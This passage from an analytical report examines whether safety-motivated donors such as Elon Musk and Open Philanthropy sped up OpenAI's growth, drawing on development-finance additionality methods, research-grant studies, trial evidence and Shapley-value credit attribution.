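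The simulation assumes that private investors have enough money for every good project. If they don't, an investor who loses one deal to a DFI will finance another, and total investment still rises. Suppose a safety-minded investor puts $10 million into one AI lab and displaces a venture capitalist, who then puts the same $10 million into a rival lab. The first lab has no more money than it would have had anyway, but AI development as a whole has gained $10 million.

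Carter was by then research director of CDC, the British DFI, which would benefit if people stopped demanding proof. But the simulations discredit favorable estimates as well as unfavorable ones, and the team published its code so others can check it.

### A probability instead of a verdict

Carter and colleagues do not think interviews can supply the missing evidence. Most entrepreneurs believe many people would want to invest in their idea, and some will tell an evaluator whatever the evaluator seems to want to hear. Private investors who look back on a successful deal tend to say they would have taken it.

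The economists therefore propose that a DFI estimate the probability that a deal is additional, such as 60 to 80%, instead of sorting deals into additional and non-additional. The DFI would write down in advance what it would expect to see if private money were available and if it were not, then weigh the facts of each deal against that list. The economists warn that a single deal may offer too few facts to narrow the range much.

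The arithmetic might go like this for a lab. An evaluator starts undecided, with a 50% chance that another investor would have supplied the whole sum. The evaluator then learns that the lab had turned down a written offer of the same size. Suppose such offers turn up in 60% of cases where the investor was replaceable, and in 10% of cases where it was not, since some offers fall through. The probability that the investor was replaceable becomes

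(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 86%

The offer is much less informative if it arrived only after the safety-minded investor had publicly committed, because the investor's name may have attracted it. If such an offer turned up in 40% of the cases where the investor was irreplaceable, it would raise the probability that the investor was replaceable only from 50% to 60%.

With an 86% chance of full replacement, the average d is 0.86, and a $10 million investment adds $1.4 million on average. But without the investment, the lab would have had either the same amount of money or $10 million less, and losing $10 million might have closed it. The average works for adding up dollars, but an estimate of months of speedup must treat the two outcomes separately.

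British International Investment (BII), formerly CDC, already works roughly this way. According to the OECD's *British International Investment's investor contribution*, its staff answer a set of questions about each deal, judge the balance of probabilities and give a rating on a four-point scale. They look for more evidence when the risk of displacing private investors is high, and reject deals where BII would make no material difference.

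### Better terms, standards and reassurance

A DFI can make a difference even to a project that would have gone ahead without it. Carter and colleagues write the expected benefit of an investment as

Δ + πΩ

Here Δ is the value of whatever the DFI does differently from a private investor, such as insisting on safer working conditions. Ω is the value of the project itself, and π is the probability that nobody else would have financed it. If Δ is worth $2 million, Ω is worth $10 million and π is 0.3, the expected benefit is $5 million, of which $2 million does not depend on π.

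Development banks similarly distinguish financial from non-financial additionality. Financial additionality means supplying money that the recipient could not get elsewhere on reasonable terms. Non-financial additionality covers advice, higher standards and the reassurance that a respected investor gives to others. Better terms do not prove that the project needed the bank. If a company would have accepted a three-year loan from another lender, a development bank that offers it a ten-year loan improves the terms but displaces that lender.

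*Additionality as a Catalyst for Change* (2025), from the evaluation department of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, draws together 86 evaluations from several development banks. The evaluators found that financial additionality is usually strongest at the start of a project and fades as private money becomes available. Repeat deals with the same client need a fresh justification, for instance that the new deal introduces a technology or supports a reform. The evaluators also found that a development bank's presence often encouraged private investors to enter unfamiliar markets. In *Why MDBs must double down on their added value*, a summary of the findings, Kryg writes that contributions other than money often last the longest.

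Much of this evidence comes from the banks' own evaluation departments, which also complained that project records often contained too little information to support the claims. Carter and colleagues are more critical of how development banks count the private money they attract. When a bank leads a group loan, it gets credit under one common method for all the private lenders' money, as if none of them would have lent without it. Anyone who credits a lab's lead investor with the whole funding round makes the same assumption.

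It can be hard to separate the effect of a development bank's money from the effect of the reassurance it gives other investors. *Flying together* (2026), an evaluation of the EBRD's work in 12 richer economies, describes a sustainability-linked bond issued in 2021 by the Public Power Corporation, a Greek electricity company. It was the first such bond in any country where the bank works. Demand was so high that the company sold €650 million of bonds instead of €500 million. The EBRD bought €50 million, or 8%, which other buyers would probably have taken. If the bank made a difference, it did so by helping to set the bond's standards or by reassuring buyers before they ordered. *Flying together* also found that the bank treats financial additionality as achieved once a deal is signed and does not check it later.

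The pattern probably applies to AI labs too. Money for a new lab with no products is likely to have a lower d than money for the same lab's fifth funding round, when ordinary investors know what they are buying.

### What happens when governments pay for research

Labs mostly spend their money on research, so studies of research grants are the closest economic parallel. They also have an advantage over the studies of DFIs, because grant officials often rank applicants and keep the list. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used the US Department of Energy's rankings of small companies that applied for research grants. Companies ranked just above the cut-off should be much like those just below it, so any later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

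The first-stage grants, worth about $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, a 2014 draft by Howell, reports a rise from 10% to 19%. Winners also produced more patents and earned more revenue, especially if they had been short of cash. Howell thinks it unlikely that the grants helped simply because investors treated them as an endorsement.

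The same programme's larger second-stage grants, worth about $1 million, did much less. In the NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that they had no measurable effect beyond a small increase in patents. Almost 40% of first-stage winners did not apply for the second stage, and those who did tended to be the weaker companies. A small early grant can therefore attract more private money than a much larger one later. However, the evidence is strongest for companies near the cut-off, whereas a lab with famous founders would probably have ranked near the top.

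Howell's slides for the National Academies cite two earlier studies of such grants, which disagree. Wallsten studied 367 companies that won grants in the early 1990s and 90 that did not, and found that the grants displaced the companies' own research spending. Lerner found that winners grew faster than similar companies, but only in regions with a lot of venture capital. The Department of Energy study deserves more weight on whether grants attract investors because it had a better comparison group, but none of these studies supports using one value of d for every grant.

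Research money can also go into higher pay without producing much more research. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued this in 1998, after finding that US government research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers. It takes years to train a scientist, so when a funder suddenly offers more money, much of it goes to people who would have done similar work anyway. If a gift adds $3 million to a lab's budget after displacement, and $1 million of that goes into higher pay for existing staff, the lab has only $2 million for extra research.

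Higher pay at one lab also makes researchers more expensive for its rivals, so a gift that speeds up one lab may slow others. This effect should weaken over time as high salaries draw more people into the field.

### Evidence about a particular lab

Several kinds of evidence can raise or lower an estimate of d, though each can mislead. Some come from the questions BII asks, such as what the company did to find private money and whether similar companies had recently found it.

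| Evidence from the time of the deal | Effect on d | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The lab rejected a firm offer of similar size | Raises it | The offer may have depended on the safety-minded investor taking part |
| Investors wanted more shares than the lab was selling | Raises it | The safety-minded investor's name may have created the demand |
| Donors had promised money that the lab had not yet used | Raises it | Donors can break a promise or attach new conditions |
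| The lab had enough cash for two years | Raises it | The lab may have been spending slowly because it was unsure of more |
| Other investors looked at the lab and declined | Lowers it | They may have objected to the price and returned with a lower offer |
| Others would join only if this investor did | Lowers it, perhaps below zero | They may have been bargaining |
| Investors were avoiding the whole industry | Lowers it | The lab might have needed to wait only a few months |

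An oversubscribed round, in which investors want more shares than are for sale, can overstate displacement, because some of the demand may come from investors who are following the safety-minded one. Suppose a lab raises $100 million, including $40 million from a safety-minded investor, and other investors had asked for $120 million of shares in total. If none of that demand depended on the safety-minded investor, the others could have filled the round by themselves, and d is 1. If half of it came from followers, the lab would have had only $60 million of orders without the safety-minded investor and fallen $40 million short, so d is 0. If two-thirds came from followers, the lab would have raised only $40 million, and d is −0.5. Evaluators therefore need to know who had committed before the safety-minded investor did.

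A lab's cash and unused pledges affect when a new gift can make a difference. Its runway is the number of months it can keep going on the money it has. If a lab has $24 million and spends $1 million a month, its runway is two years, and a $6 million gift pays for months 25 to 30. Without the gift, the lab would have two years to find another donor. The gift can change the lab's work sooner only if the lab feels secure enough to start spending faster, which evaluators could check by comparing hiring plans from before and after the gift. A lab with three months of cash and no pledges might not survive without the same $6 million.

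## Would OpenAI have grown as fast without its safety-motivated donors?

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that its donors had committed $1 billion. By the end of 2020 it had received about $133 million in donations, slightly more than half of it from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Microsoft's first investment, in July 2019, was $1 billion.

### How much the donors gave

The billion-dollar figure was Musk's idea. OpenAI (2024), responding to a lawsuit Musk had just filed, says his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wrote that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and that he would cover whatever others didn't provide.

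ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page of figures from the nonprofit's tax filings, gives the sums that arrived.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million |
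| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | $21.3 million |

Spending falls in 2019 because OpenAI set up a for-profit company that March and moved its staff there. The contributions add up to $133.2 million, which matches the total OpenAI (2025) gave in a court motion.

Musk's estimate of how much he gave OpenAI has shrunk. In 2023 he posted that it was $100 million, then told CNBC it was about $50 million (The Tribune, *Musk never donated 100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI*). His 2024 complaint put it at more than $44 million (reprinted in HackerNoon, *Musk Says He Did All the Heavy Lifting in OpenAI's Early Years*, 2024). Under oath in April 2026 he said $38 million (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). The last figure is the most reliable, because Musk had an incentive to give a larger one and the judge had already treated it as undisputed. Her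 ruling lists $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's office (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Nearly all the rest came in quarterly gifts of $5 million.

In January 2026 Musk's lawyers said that his $38 million was 60% of OpenAI's early seed funding, as The News' *Musk seeks 134bn payout from OpenAI, Microsoft in wrongful gains dispute* reported. That would make the total $63 million, less than the $68 million that he and Open Philanthropy gave together. The $38 million and the 60% probably cover different periods. By the end of 2017 Musk had given about $28 million, including rent, out of $47 million, which is 60%. The other $10 million was rent he paid after leaving the board in February 2018. Over the whole period his share was 29% and Open Philanthropy's was 23%.

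Safety-motivated donors therefore gave at least $68 million, or $30 million if Musk doesn't count as one. The total is probably a little higher, since OpenAI named Jaan Tallinn among its new donors in February 2018. That announcement gives no amount, and he may only have pledged money, but it is better evidence than Semafor's later account that he gave nothing.

### What the founders thought they needed

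At first the founders worried more about finding good people than about getting computers. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, told Musk that powerful ideas come from top people and that big clusters of computers "play a less important role". His email appears in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a collection that OpenAI (2024) published during its lawsuit with Musk. OpenAI chose and redacted these emails to make Musk look bad, but the founders wrote them long before anyone was arguing about who had caused what.

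By June 2017 Sutskever thought differently. Researchers had learned to run one experiment on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, so a lab now needed 10 to 100 times as many to compete. OpenAI had 600. In July Sutskever asked for 5,000, which he expected to cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. He guessed that Google Brain, a Google research group, had about 100,000.

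One $10 million instalment from Open Philanthropy would have covered more than half of that expansion. A gift of this size could speed up the next year's experiments, but Sutskever also guessed that human-level AI might take nearly $10 billion of hardware, and no donor was offering anything close to that.

The founders looked for other ways to raise money during 2017. In September, Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of company, according to call notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*. By OpenAI's account, he wanted most of the shares and the job of chief executive. When the others refused, he proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, which would have given it a $1 billion budget right away, but they refused that too. They also considered selling a cryptocurrency to the public, but had dropped the idea by January 2018, when Musk told them he would not support it.

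### What happened when Musk stopped paying

On 20 September 2017 Musk told his co-founders by email that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they committed to the nonprofit. His last quarterly gift had come in May, according to the trial report *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*. His withdrawal is the closest thing to a test of how OpenAI fared without a major donor.

OpenAI kept growing. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and running costs during the gap. In 2018, donations rose by half and spending by 80%.

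Altman testified that Musk had "abandoned" OpenAI and put it in "a very difficult place" (Desmarais 2026). He also testified that he and Brockman raised about $50 million from donors, which was not nearly enough (Mendocino Voice). They had aimed for $100 million in 2018, according to another trial report, *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. It lists the major donors as Hoffman's foundation, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell, Good Ventures, Amazon's cloud business, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda Research, and Fidelity Charitable, which passes on other people's gifts.

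Altman's testimony suited OpenAI because it made Musk look unreliable, but it also supported Musk's claim that his money had mattered. OpenAI's financial accounts are mostly consistent with the testimony. At the end of 2018 its assets exceeded its debts by only $2.2 million, about two weeks' spending. Yet that December Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". He may have been counting money that investors had promised, or trying to impress Musk, who had predicted that the lab would fail.

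The test has two flaws. Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020, more than a year after Microsoft invested, so OpenAI never had to manage without his support before it had Microsoft's money. Open Philanthropy, its other large donor, was also still funding it. The events of 2018 therefore show only how OpenAI coped with losing Musk's quarterly gifts while it still had this other support.

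The search for investors took time. OpenAI set up its for-profit company 18 months after Musk's email, and Microsoft invested four months after that.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

Open Philanthropy made the grant to OpenAI mainly for the partnership and the board seat. Ben Hoffman wrote in a 2017 blog post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, that Open Philanthropy did not think OpenAI was underfunded. He was attacking the grant, so he had no reason to make excuses for the funders.

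Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies Good Ventures, has given the fullest defence. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had reread messages from the period and talked to Holden Karnofsky. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run low on money sooner, and so created the for-profit and raised its 2019 round earlier. He also thought the first donors might instead have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started at "effectively 0%", and recalled that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join without seeming to need the money.

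Moskovitz is right that the grant did not create OpenAI. The rest of his account is harder to accept on his word, because he was writing years later to people who blamed him for speeding up AI.

The $30 million grant was large compared with OpenAI's budget. An often-quoted figure puts OpenAI's cloud computing bill for 2017 at $7.9 million, a quarter of its spending. At that rate of total spending, the grant would have lasted about eleven months. The tax filing gives slightly lower spending for 2017, which raises the estimate to twelve and a half months. At the 2018 rate, the grant would have lasted seven months.

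OpenAI received the money in instalments, however. If Open Philanthropy paid $10 million in each calendar year, its payments covered 35% of OpenAI's spending in 2017 and 19% in 2018. Without those two instalments, OpenAI would have been about $18 million short at the end of 2018, unless it had spent less or found the money elsewhere.

Another participant in the forum discussion argued that even a modest sum could have been decisive, because research at the frontier is a gamble. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. If OpenAI could have afforded N experiments without the grant, then 30 more raise its chance of at least one breakthrough by

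0.99ᴺ × (1 − 0.99³⁰)

If OpenAI could otherwise have afforded only 30 experiments, the grant adds 19 percentage points to the chance of success. If it could have afforded 103, matching the $103 million that other donors gave by 2020, the grant adds nine points. With $970 million from elsewhere, the grant adds almost nothing. The 1% chance of success per experiment is invented, but the example shows that the grant's effect depends heavily on how much other money OpenAI could have obtained.

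Moskovitz replied that OpenAI could in theory have called on the original pledges of up to $1 billion. But those pledges were worth much less than they seemed, because Musk, who had promised to cover any shortfall, stopped his quarterly gifts within months of the grant.

His other, stronger reply was that OpenAI needed only enough progress to raise another $30 million on whatever terms it could get, not a breakthrough worth $1 billion, to survive. It had made some progress by August 2017, when its program beat top human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That was only a few months after the grant, so Open Philanthropy's money can't have paid for much of that work.

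#### Who else would have paid?

The investment test is whether an ordinary donor or investor would have paid for the same plan. Microsoft was interested from the beginning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, shared OpenAI's launch announcement within the company the day after it came out, and in 2016 Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing in return for being credited as a sponsor. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he was talking to had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". Brockman was trying to persuade Musk that OpenAI had a future, so he may have exaggerated.

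As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to sell, so it could make little use of investors' interest. Donors could give immediately, but in 2018 they gave only half of what OpenAI asked for. Without Open Philanthropy's money that year, Altman would have had to ask people who had already given as much as they wanted to, or quickly set up a company. The grant looked easy to replace in March 2017, when Musk was still donating, but much harder to replace a year later.

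The barrier test adds little evidence that the grant sped up OpenAI's growth. The grant may have reassured researchers who worried about safety, but there is no sign that OpenAI had trouble hiring because it lacked a safety-minded funder.

As for common practice, readers who commented on Ben Hoffman's post named four other big research groups, at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, and said all were older than OpenAI. These groups show that much the same research could go ahead without safety-motivated donors. But they were funded from their parent companies' profits, so Verra would probably exclude them from its count as essentially different. Moskovitz preferred to compare OpenAI with Vicarious, an independent AI lab that kept raising money because investors liked its story and its small successes. Vicarious is a closer match, though it was a company that could sell shares, and Moskovitz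 sat on its board.

OpenAI would almost certainly have survived without the grant, but probably with less to spend for a while. A reasonable guess is that other funders would have replaced 30–80% of the first two instalments by the end of 2018. That leaves $4–14 million that only Open Philanthropy supplied, enough for one to three months of work at OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending. If nobody had replaced any of the two instalments, the loss would have been nearly five months of work. These estimates assume that progress is proportional to spending, which is crude because a single large experiment can matter so much. The third instalment probably mattered less, since Microsoft invested in 2019.

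The grant could also have slowed OpenAI's growth. Moskovitz hoped that it had "slowed acceleration". With less money, OpenAI might have accepted Tesla's billion dollars or taken on investors a year sooner, and then had far more computers in 2018 than it did. Musk's withdrawal is evidence against this, because OpenAI lost a major source of cash and still took 22 months to secure Microsoft's investment. But Open Philanthropy's money made that loss less severe, so the episode doesn't rule out a slowing effect.

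### Musk's money and name

When OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk about the unpaid billion, Musk answered that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and said, "Without me, it would not exist." He was then seeking up to $134 billion in damages, and OpenAI had just as strong an interest in making him look dispensable. The trial did not settle whether OpenAI would have existed without him, because the jury found that he had sued too late and never ruled on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

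Without Musk, someone else would have had to raise $28 million in 2016 and 2017, and Altman was the most likely person to try. He ran Y Combinator, a well-connected startup investor, and in November 2015 he was still planning to call the lab "YC AI". Musk objected that the name made it sound like a subsidiary. OpenAI's application for tax exemption listed a $10 million loan from Altman, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The chipmaker Nvidia gave the lab a supercomputer that others were waiting for, according to *Evidence exhibits Elon Musk Sam Altman OpenAI trial*. The realistic alternative is therefore a smaller lab attached to Y Combinator, with perhaps half of Musk's money replaced.

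Musk's unpaid pledge may have mattered as well. A researcher thinking of leaving Google would want to know that the new lab would last, and a billionaire's promise to cover any shortfall was reassuring. But it also gave other donors a reason to hold back, since Musk had said he would pay if they didn't. Nobody seems to have recorded which effect was larger.

The best case that Musk made a difference rests on the barrier test, because researchers were the scarce resource in OpenAI's first year. In his complaint, Musk says he hired Sutskever away from Google and helped bring in Tim Salimans and Filip Wolski, while Google and DeepMind made lavish counter-offers. This is a plaintiff's account, but parts of it fit other evidence. Musk promised on launch day to make recruiting his "absolute top priority", and OpenAI paid Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016, a sixth of its spending that year.

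Other people also recruited for OpenAI. Brockman later wrote about his recruiting in the early days, and Altman already had Sutskever on his planned board in November 2015. Musk also drew people away from OpenAI. He helped recruit one of its researchers, Andrej Karpathy, to Tesla, and told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that it could pitch jobs to OpenAI's staff. An estimate of Musk's effect on hiring that credits him with bringing in Sutskever must also account for the loss of Karpathy.

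The common practice test is no help here, because none of the rival labs was an independent nonprofit.

Musk's emails are hard to reconcile with his testimony. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically, and said that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. If he was right, $38 million can't have decided whether OpenAI caught up with Google, though it could still have been essential to starting the lab.

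Altman and Brockman would probably have started some kind of lab without Musk (perhaps a 60 to 80% chance), because they had a plan, contacts and some money of their own. That lab would have been slower. Musk's $28 million would cover almost a year of spending at the 2017 rate, so if other people had replaced half of it, OpenAI would have been about six months behind at the end of 2017. A fair range for the delay from losing his money alone is three months to a year. Losing Sutskever could have delayed the lab far longer, but budgets can't be used to estimate by how much. After 2017 Musk's effect was much smaller, because he was paying little besides the rent.

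### Without either donor

Each of these estimates assumes that the other donor still gave, and Open Philanthropy's money began to arrive in the year Musk's quarterly gifts stopped. If neither had given anything and nobody had replaced them, OpenAI would have received $9 million in its first two years, a period in which it spent $40 million.

Some of the donors who replaced Musk also belonged to the safety movement or had ties to it. Good Ventures was a major donor in 2018, Tallinn was on the list of new donors, and Bankman-Fried, who was close to effective altruism, gave through Alameda. Without the safety movement, OpenAI would not have had these donors either, but it would still have had Reid Hoffman, Newell, Amazon and Microsoft.

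Microsoft could have given OpenAI many times what all the donors gave, but it invested only after they had paid for three years of work. In March 2018, when Altman sent Microsoft his plans for a commercial venture, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether the big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine that they had paid to gather talent so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". The following year OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the company that Microsoft then invested in.

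## How much of a lab's success can be credited to one funder?

When Elon Musk sued OpenAI, he hired the economist C. Paul Wazzan to estimate how much of its success he could claim. Wazzan concluded that the $38 million Musk had given, along with his recruiting and reputation, accounted for 50–75% of the value of the OpenAI nonprofit, or between $65.5 billion and $109.4 billion.

### Wazzan's calculation

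Darrow's *Looking Past Valuation Headlines*, a commentary on the case, sets out the steps. Wazzan started with the value of OpenAI's for-profit company, took the part that belonged to the nonprofit, and credited Musk with 50–75% of that part. The Information put the company's valuation at $500 billion, and the nonprofit owned about 26.2% of it. The lower figure is therefore

$500 billion × 0.262 × 0.5 = $65.5 billion

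The upper figure implies a higher valuation, because 75% of the same stake would be only $98 billion. Wazzan also attributed $13.3–25.1 billion of Microsoft's gains to Musk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The 50–75% came from four considerations, which the judge listed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026):

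- Musk's share of the donations before he left the board in 2018.
- The stake he would have had in a company that the founders discussed in 2017 but never created.
- His stake in xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023.
- What he contributed besides money, such as recruiting.

Musk's share of the donations depends heavily on the period, since it was about 60% up to the end of 2017 but 29% up to the end of 2020. For a $131 billion stake, those shares come to $79 billion and $38 billion. Wazzan argued that seed funding mattered more than later gifts. This is plausible, since early money is usually the hardest to replace, but he couldn't say when OpenAI had become established enough for later gifts to matter less.

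OpenAI and Microsoft also disputed the other considerations in OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026). They argued that the 2017 proposal assumed a $100 million investment that Musk never made, and that Wazzan looked at Musk's stakes in five companies but used only the largest, in xAI. They also said that nobody could repeat Wazzan's calculation because he gave no weights to the four considerations.

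OpenAI's main objection was that Wazzan had not worked out anyone else's share. He testified that the other contributors were in "the piece that's left over", and he couldn't name them all. He had credited Musk with recruiting Ilya Sutskever and Durk Kingma, but he couldn't say whether Sutskever's work was worth more than Musk's part in hiring him, and he didn't know who Kingma was. OpenAI made these points in a brief arguing that the jury shouldn't hear from Wazzan, but they come from his own sworn testimony.

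Musk's lawyers replied that Wazzan had accounted for OpenAI's employees by setting aside their stake. That is a fair answer for work done after 2019, when the for-profit company existed, but it doesn't cover the staff's earlier work for the nonprofit.

At a hearing in March 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would understand that Wazzan was "pulling these numbers out of the air", The Information reported. When Musk's lawyer mentioned the 50–75%, she added "or 2%", which would have reduced the lower figure to $2.6 billion. She also said that without Wazzan, Musk would have no evidence of damages and the trial would be over, according to PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*.

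The judge allowed the testimony. In her written order, she explained that she had to decide whether the method was reliable enough for a jury to hear, not whether she agreed with it. She thought that valuing Silicon Valley startups was unusual enough to excuse the lack of an accepted method. She also cited passages of Wazzan's report to reject the complaint that he had ignored other people. Musk's percentage of donations does compare him with other donors, but Wazzan put no figure on anyone else's ideas or work.

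No court decided whether the percentage was right. The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and its verdict interrupted a hearing on possible remedies, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. His lawyers said they would appeal.

### Attribution and additionality

Wazzan assumed that OpenAI had done wrong, then asked what share of the gains a court could fairly attribute to Musk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that damages experts may assume causation and leave other witnesses to prove it. So Wazzan never had to estimate what OpenAI would have become without Musk.

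Wazzan's 50–75% is an attribution share, which could be far from the difference Musk made. If OpenAI would never have existed without Musk, as he testified, his additionality is all of OpenAI, more than Wazzan credited to him. If Sam Altman would have started much the same lab without Musk and caught up by 2019, Musk's additionality is small, even though he gave 60% of the early money.

Shares of credit for a lab's success must add up to 100%, but estimates of how much difference each contributor made can add up to more. Suppose OpenAI would have failed without Musk's money and would also have failed without Sutskever's research. Each man then accounts for a 100% difference, and the total is 200%. The total can exceed 100% because each estimate compares what happened with a different hypothetical, in which only that man was missing.

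### Three donors

The shares of credit can also add up to less than 100%, which matters more for the dispute over safety-motivated funding. Suppose a lab has three donors. A gives $38 million, B gives $30 million and C gives $62 million. The lab succeeds if it receives at least $70 million and otherwise closes. A and B give because they worry about AI, and C gives for other reasons. The amounts are close to what OpenAI received from Musk, Open Philanthropy and everyone else, respectively, but the threshold is invented.

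| Who withdraws | What the lab still receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $130 million | Succeeds |
| A | $92 million | Succeeds |
| B | $100 million | Succeeds |
| A and B | $62 million | Closes |
| C | $68 million | Closes |

The safety-motivated donors, A and B, can each truthfully say that the lab would have succeeded without their own money, but it would have closed if both had withheld funding. The lab would also have closed without C's money, so a critic can't say that A and B were solely responsible for its success.

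Donors A, B and C gave 29%, 23% and 48% of the money. These percentages don't show that the lab could do without A or B but not C.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides credit in a way that takes account of who was needed. The calculation treats donors as arriving one at a time and credits the lab's success to whoever brings the total to $70 million. A donor's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of arrival. With three donors, there are six possible orders.

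| Order of arrival | Running total, in $ million | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 38, 68, 130 | C |
| A, C, B | 38, 100, 130 | C |
| B, A, C | 30, 68, 130 | C |
| B, C, A | 30, 92, 130 | C |
| C, A, B | 62, 100, 130 | A |
| C, B, A | 62, 92, 130 | B |

A and B each have a Shapley value of 1/6, and C has 4/6. In general, if N is the set of all n contributors and v(S) is what a group S would achieve by itself, the Shapley value of contributor i is

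φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of people in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the people in S arrive before i. The second is what i adds on arrival. For A, the second bracket is zero unless S contains only C, which happens in one order out of six.

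A gave $8 million more than B but gets the same credit, because the extra money never changes the result. In the card game in *Shapley values an introductory example*, two players likewise hold different cards but get equal credit because they add equally to the team's score. The introductory EA Forum article *Shapley values* lists equal credit for equal contributions among the method's advantages. It also notes that the values always add up to the total and that nobody gains by joining first or last.

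The usual counterfactual test counts only the orders in which a donor gives last. For A, those are the fourth and sixth rows of the table, and A adds nothing in either. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which the donor gives before some of the others.

It still can't replace an estimate of additionality. The next table keeps the three gifts the same and changes only what the lab needs.

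| Least the lab needs | Without A | Without B | Without A and B | Without C | Shapley values of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | 1/6, 1/6, 4/6 |
| $70 million | Succeeds | Succeeds | Closes | Closes | 1/6, 1/6, 4/6 |
| $95 million | Closes | Succeeds | Closes | Closes | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| $110 million | Closes | Closes | Closes | Closes | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

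The Shapley values are identical in the first two rows. But if the lab needs $60 million, it would succeed without A and B, while if it needs $70 million, it would fail if both withdrew. So even if we knew the exact Shapley values for OpenAI's donors, we couldn't tell from them whether the safety-motivated donors had sped up the lab.

A donor's share of the money, Shapley value and additionality differ here because of thresholds. They would all be the same percentage if every dollar bought the same amount of progress and no gift affected any other. The estimate that Open Philanthropy's grant bought OpenAI one to three months was based on the assumption that progress was proportional to spending, so it leaves out any threshold effects.

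### The argument over Shapley values in philanthropy

Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* that effective altruists should use Shapley values instead of simple counterfactuals, which give odd results, such as double counting, when several people contribute. Suppose a project would do $100 million worth of good, but only if three donors each give $40 million. Each donor reasons that the project will fail without their $40 million, and so credits their gift with the full $100 million of good. All three give, spending $120 million to achieve $100 million worth of good. With Shapley values, each donor would claim only about $33 million of the benefit and would see that giving $40 million wasn't worth it.

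*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) applied the idea to a problem Open Philanthropy had posed about how donors should coordinate. If two donors both want to fund a charity, each may hold back, hoping the other will pay. A shared method for dividing the credit could help them agree on how to split the cost.

Relying on Shapley values can go wrong if two of the donors to the same $100 million project have already paid and can't get their money back. The third can still achieve $100 million worth of good for $40 million and ought to pay. A donor who went by the Shapley value would refuse, and the first $80 million would be wasted. Shapley values make sense here while the donors are still deciding together, but once the others have committed, the ordinary counterfactual is a better guide.

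Shapley values can also give credit for redundant funding. If ten funders are each willing to pay a lab's whole budget, each gets 1/10 of the credit. An eleventh willing funder would get 1/11 of the credit without adding anything, even though its money might have paid for something nobody else would support.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who holds that people should measure the good they do by comparing it with what would have happened anyway. The essay then argues for using Shapley values when people are cooperating. Limiting them to that case seems sensible, because people who have worked together need some way to share credit or blame, and Shapley values are a fair one. A funder choosing where to send the next grant needs to know what the grant would change, and the way to avoid double counting there is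 to predict better what other funders will do.

Shapley values are also hard to apply in practice because they depend on who is listed as a contributor. Suppose C was two donors who gave $31 million each. No two of the four donors could then reach $70 million, but any three could, so each gets 1/4. A's credit rises from 1/6 to 1/4 even though A did nothing different. OpenAI had many other donors, and a full list would also include its founders and early researchers. With ten contributors, someone would have to estimate what would have been achieved by each of 1,024 combinations, only one of which ever existed.

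### One gift, one funder or a shared policy

Combining donors also changes the result. If A and B count as a single safety-motivated donor of $68 million, neither that donor nor C can reach the threshold alone, so each gets half the credit. Counted separately, A and B got only a third of the credit between them. Anyone who measures additionality must likewise choose whether to measure the effect of a gift, a funder or a movement, because these can differ.

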